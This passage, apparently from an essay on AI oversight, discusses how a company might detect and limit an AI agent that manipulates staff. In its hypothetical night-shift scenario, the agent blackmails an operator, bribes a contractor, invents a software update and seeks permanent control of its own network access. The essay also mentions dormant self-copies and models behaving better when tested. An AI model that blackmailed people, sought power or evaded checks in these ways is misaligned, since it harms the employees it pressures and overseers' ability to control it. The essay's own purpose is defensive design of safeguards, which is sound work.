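Reading the chats also intrudes on staff. The dispatcher may have told the agent things about his loneliness that he has told nobody else. If he learns that his manager reads them, he may move to a private chatbot that the company can't see. A reasonable compromise would be to open the record only when someone asks to widen an AI system's powers, and have a person outside the messenger's line of management read the agent's side first, since any threat or bribe would be there. The reader could turn to the messenger's replies only if something in the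 agent's messages made it necessary.

Unlike hostage negotiators, overseers of AI systems can often switch off the suspected source of the pressure. While the agent is paused, it can't listen to an interview, suggest answers or edit the logs. The stop button that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems would serve this purpose. The company should pause the agent for every interview of this kind, so that a pause doesn't reveal which employee has raised concerns.

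Pausing the agent also has limits. The operator may not believe it is really off, and may fear what it will do when it comes back. It could have scheduled an email to her manager before the pause, so technicians should also suspend any tasks it has set up. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. A pause can also interrupt services that depend on the agent, so the company should practise running without it. If the company restarts the agent after the interview without removing its access to the record of the skipped check, the operator is in the same position as before.

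Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems, unlike people, can go through large numbers of automated tests very quickly. The company could therefore investigate the agent without questioning the operator further. Technicians could run a copy of the agent a hundred times in a sealed imitation of the company's network, cutting off its access and giving it a fictional operator with a mistake to hide. If it threatens the fictional operator in 20 of those runs, the company has good evidence about the agent, though not proof of what happened that night. If it never does, the evidence is weaker, because models sometimes behave better in situations that look like tests.

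### When "manipulated" becomes an accusation

Any procedure for finding manipulated employees can also be used to get rid of inconvenient ones. Suppose an AI agent tells a clerk that someone has been falsifying the company's customs records, and the clerk checks the files, agrees and reports it. He is passing on an AI system's message, and the managers involved in the falsification have a reason to say that the agent manipulated him. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed political dissidents with a form of schizophrenia whose supposed symptoms included a desire to reform society.

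The label could also harm an employee who opposes the AI system. A technician who wants to shut down a profitable agent might be told that alarming stories from another chatbot have clouded his judgement. The AI agent could make the accusation itself, much as the Germans used a captured radio to discredit the two escaped SOE agents. If it expects an operator to complain, it could warn her manager that she has been under strain and that someone may be influencing her.

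False alarms make such abuse easier. If the company in the illustration has 500 employees, the first check produces about one flag per employee per year. A manager who wanted to discredit someone would usually find a real flag in that person's file, and could cite it while ignoring the flags on other employees.

The company can reduce the danger by attaching its safeguards to actions instead of people. For example, it can delay any request to change the agent's access by a day, without anyone recording an opinion about the sender. It should never delay a complaint or a report of wrongdoing this way. The clerk's report can be true even if the agent had bad motives for telling him, and an investigator can check it against the customs records. If managers could suspend the report until the clerk proved he was acting freely, they could block it indefinitely.

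When a company still needs to decide whether an agent manipulated a particular person, it should require evidence other than the person's opinion, such as a threat in the chats or figures that turn out to be false. Someone with no stake in the dispute should decide, and the employee should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. The company should delete unconfirmed flags after a short time and keep them out of personnel files. The confidential channels that Martin and Mercer recommend need the same care, because colleagues can use them to report a person who is merely unusual or unpopular.

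### The night shift again

With these rules in place, the manager can reply without working out whether the operator is under pressure. He says that any request to restore an agent's network access has to wait 24 hours and needs an approver from another depot. He would send anyone the same reply, so it doesn't reveal any suspicion to the agent. If the agent blames the operator for the delay, she can truthfully answer that the rules require it.

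The backups are urgent, so he deals with them separately. He phones the storage provider, learns that the files are missing, and has a technician copy the customs records by hand before six. The lorries leave on time and the agent stays disconnected.

In the morning the company draws an approver's name, and the approver asks the security team about the supposed software update. The team contacts the software's maker and learns there was no update that night, so the approver can refuse the request without knowing about the blackmail. Meanwhile, technicians pause the agent, and a manager from a third depot meets the operator after she has slept. The manager tells her that she won't lose her job over anything the agent may know about her, then asks what happened. Even if she says nothing is wrong, the request has failed, and someone can still search the copied chats for a threat.

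The request to give the agent permanent control of its own access goes through the same process whichever of the five employees sends it. The approver compares the engineer's figures with the storage provider's and finds that they don't match. The contractor's chats show the agent offering to pass his padded invoice. There may be no lie or explicit bargain to find in the dispatcher's case, but the approver can still refuse the request without anyone telling him that his friendship with the agent is false, because "it would be letting the agent down" is not a reason to change a network.

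The architect has to wait too, although he has done nothing wrong and nobody has misled him. The approver reads his argument, checks it against fault reports that the agent had no part in writing, and asks another engineer to look for flaws. If the argument holds up, the company could let the agent control its own access to one server for a month, with a switch outside the agent's reach that cuts the connection immediately. The agent may still have found an argument whose flaw none of them can see, but the company will have risked one server instead of the whole network.
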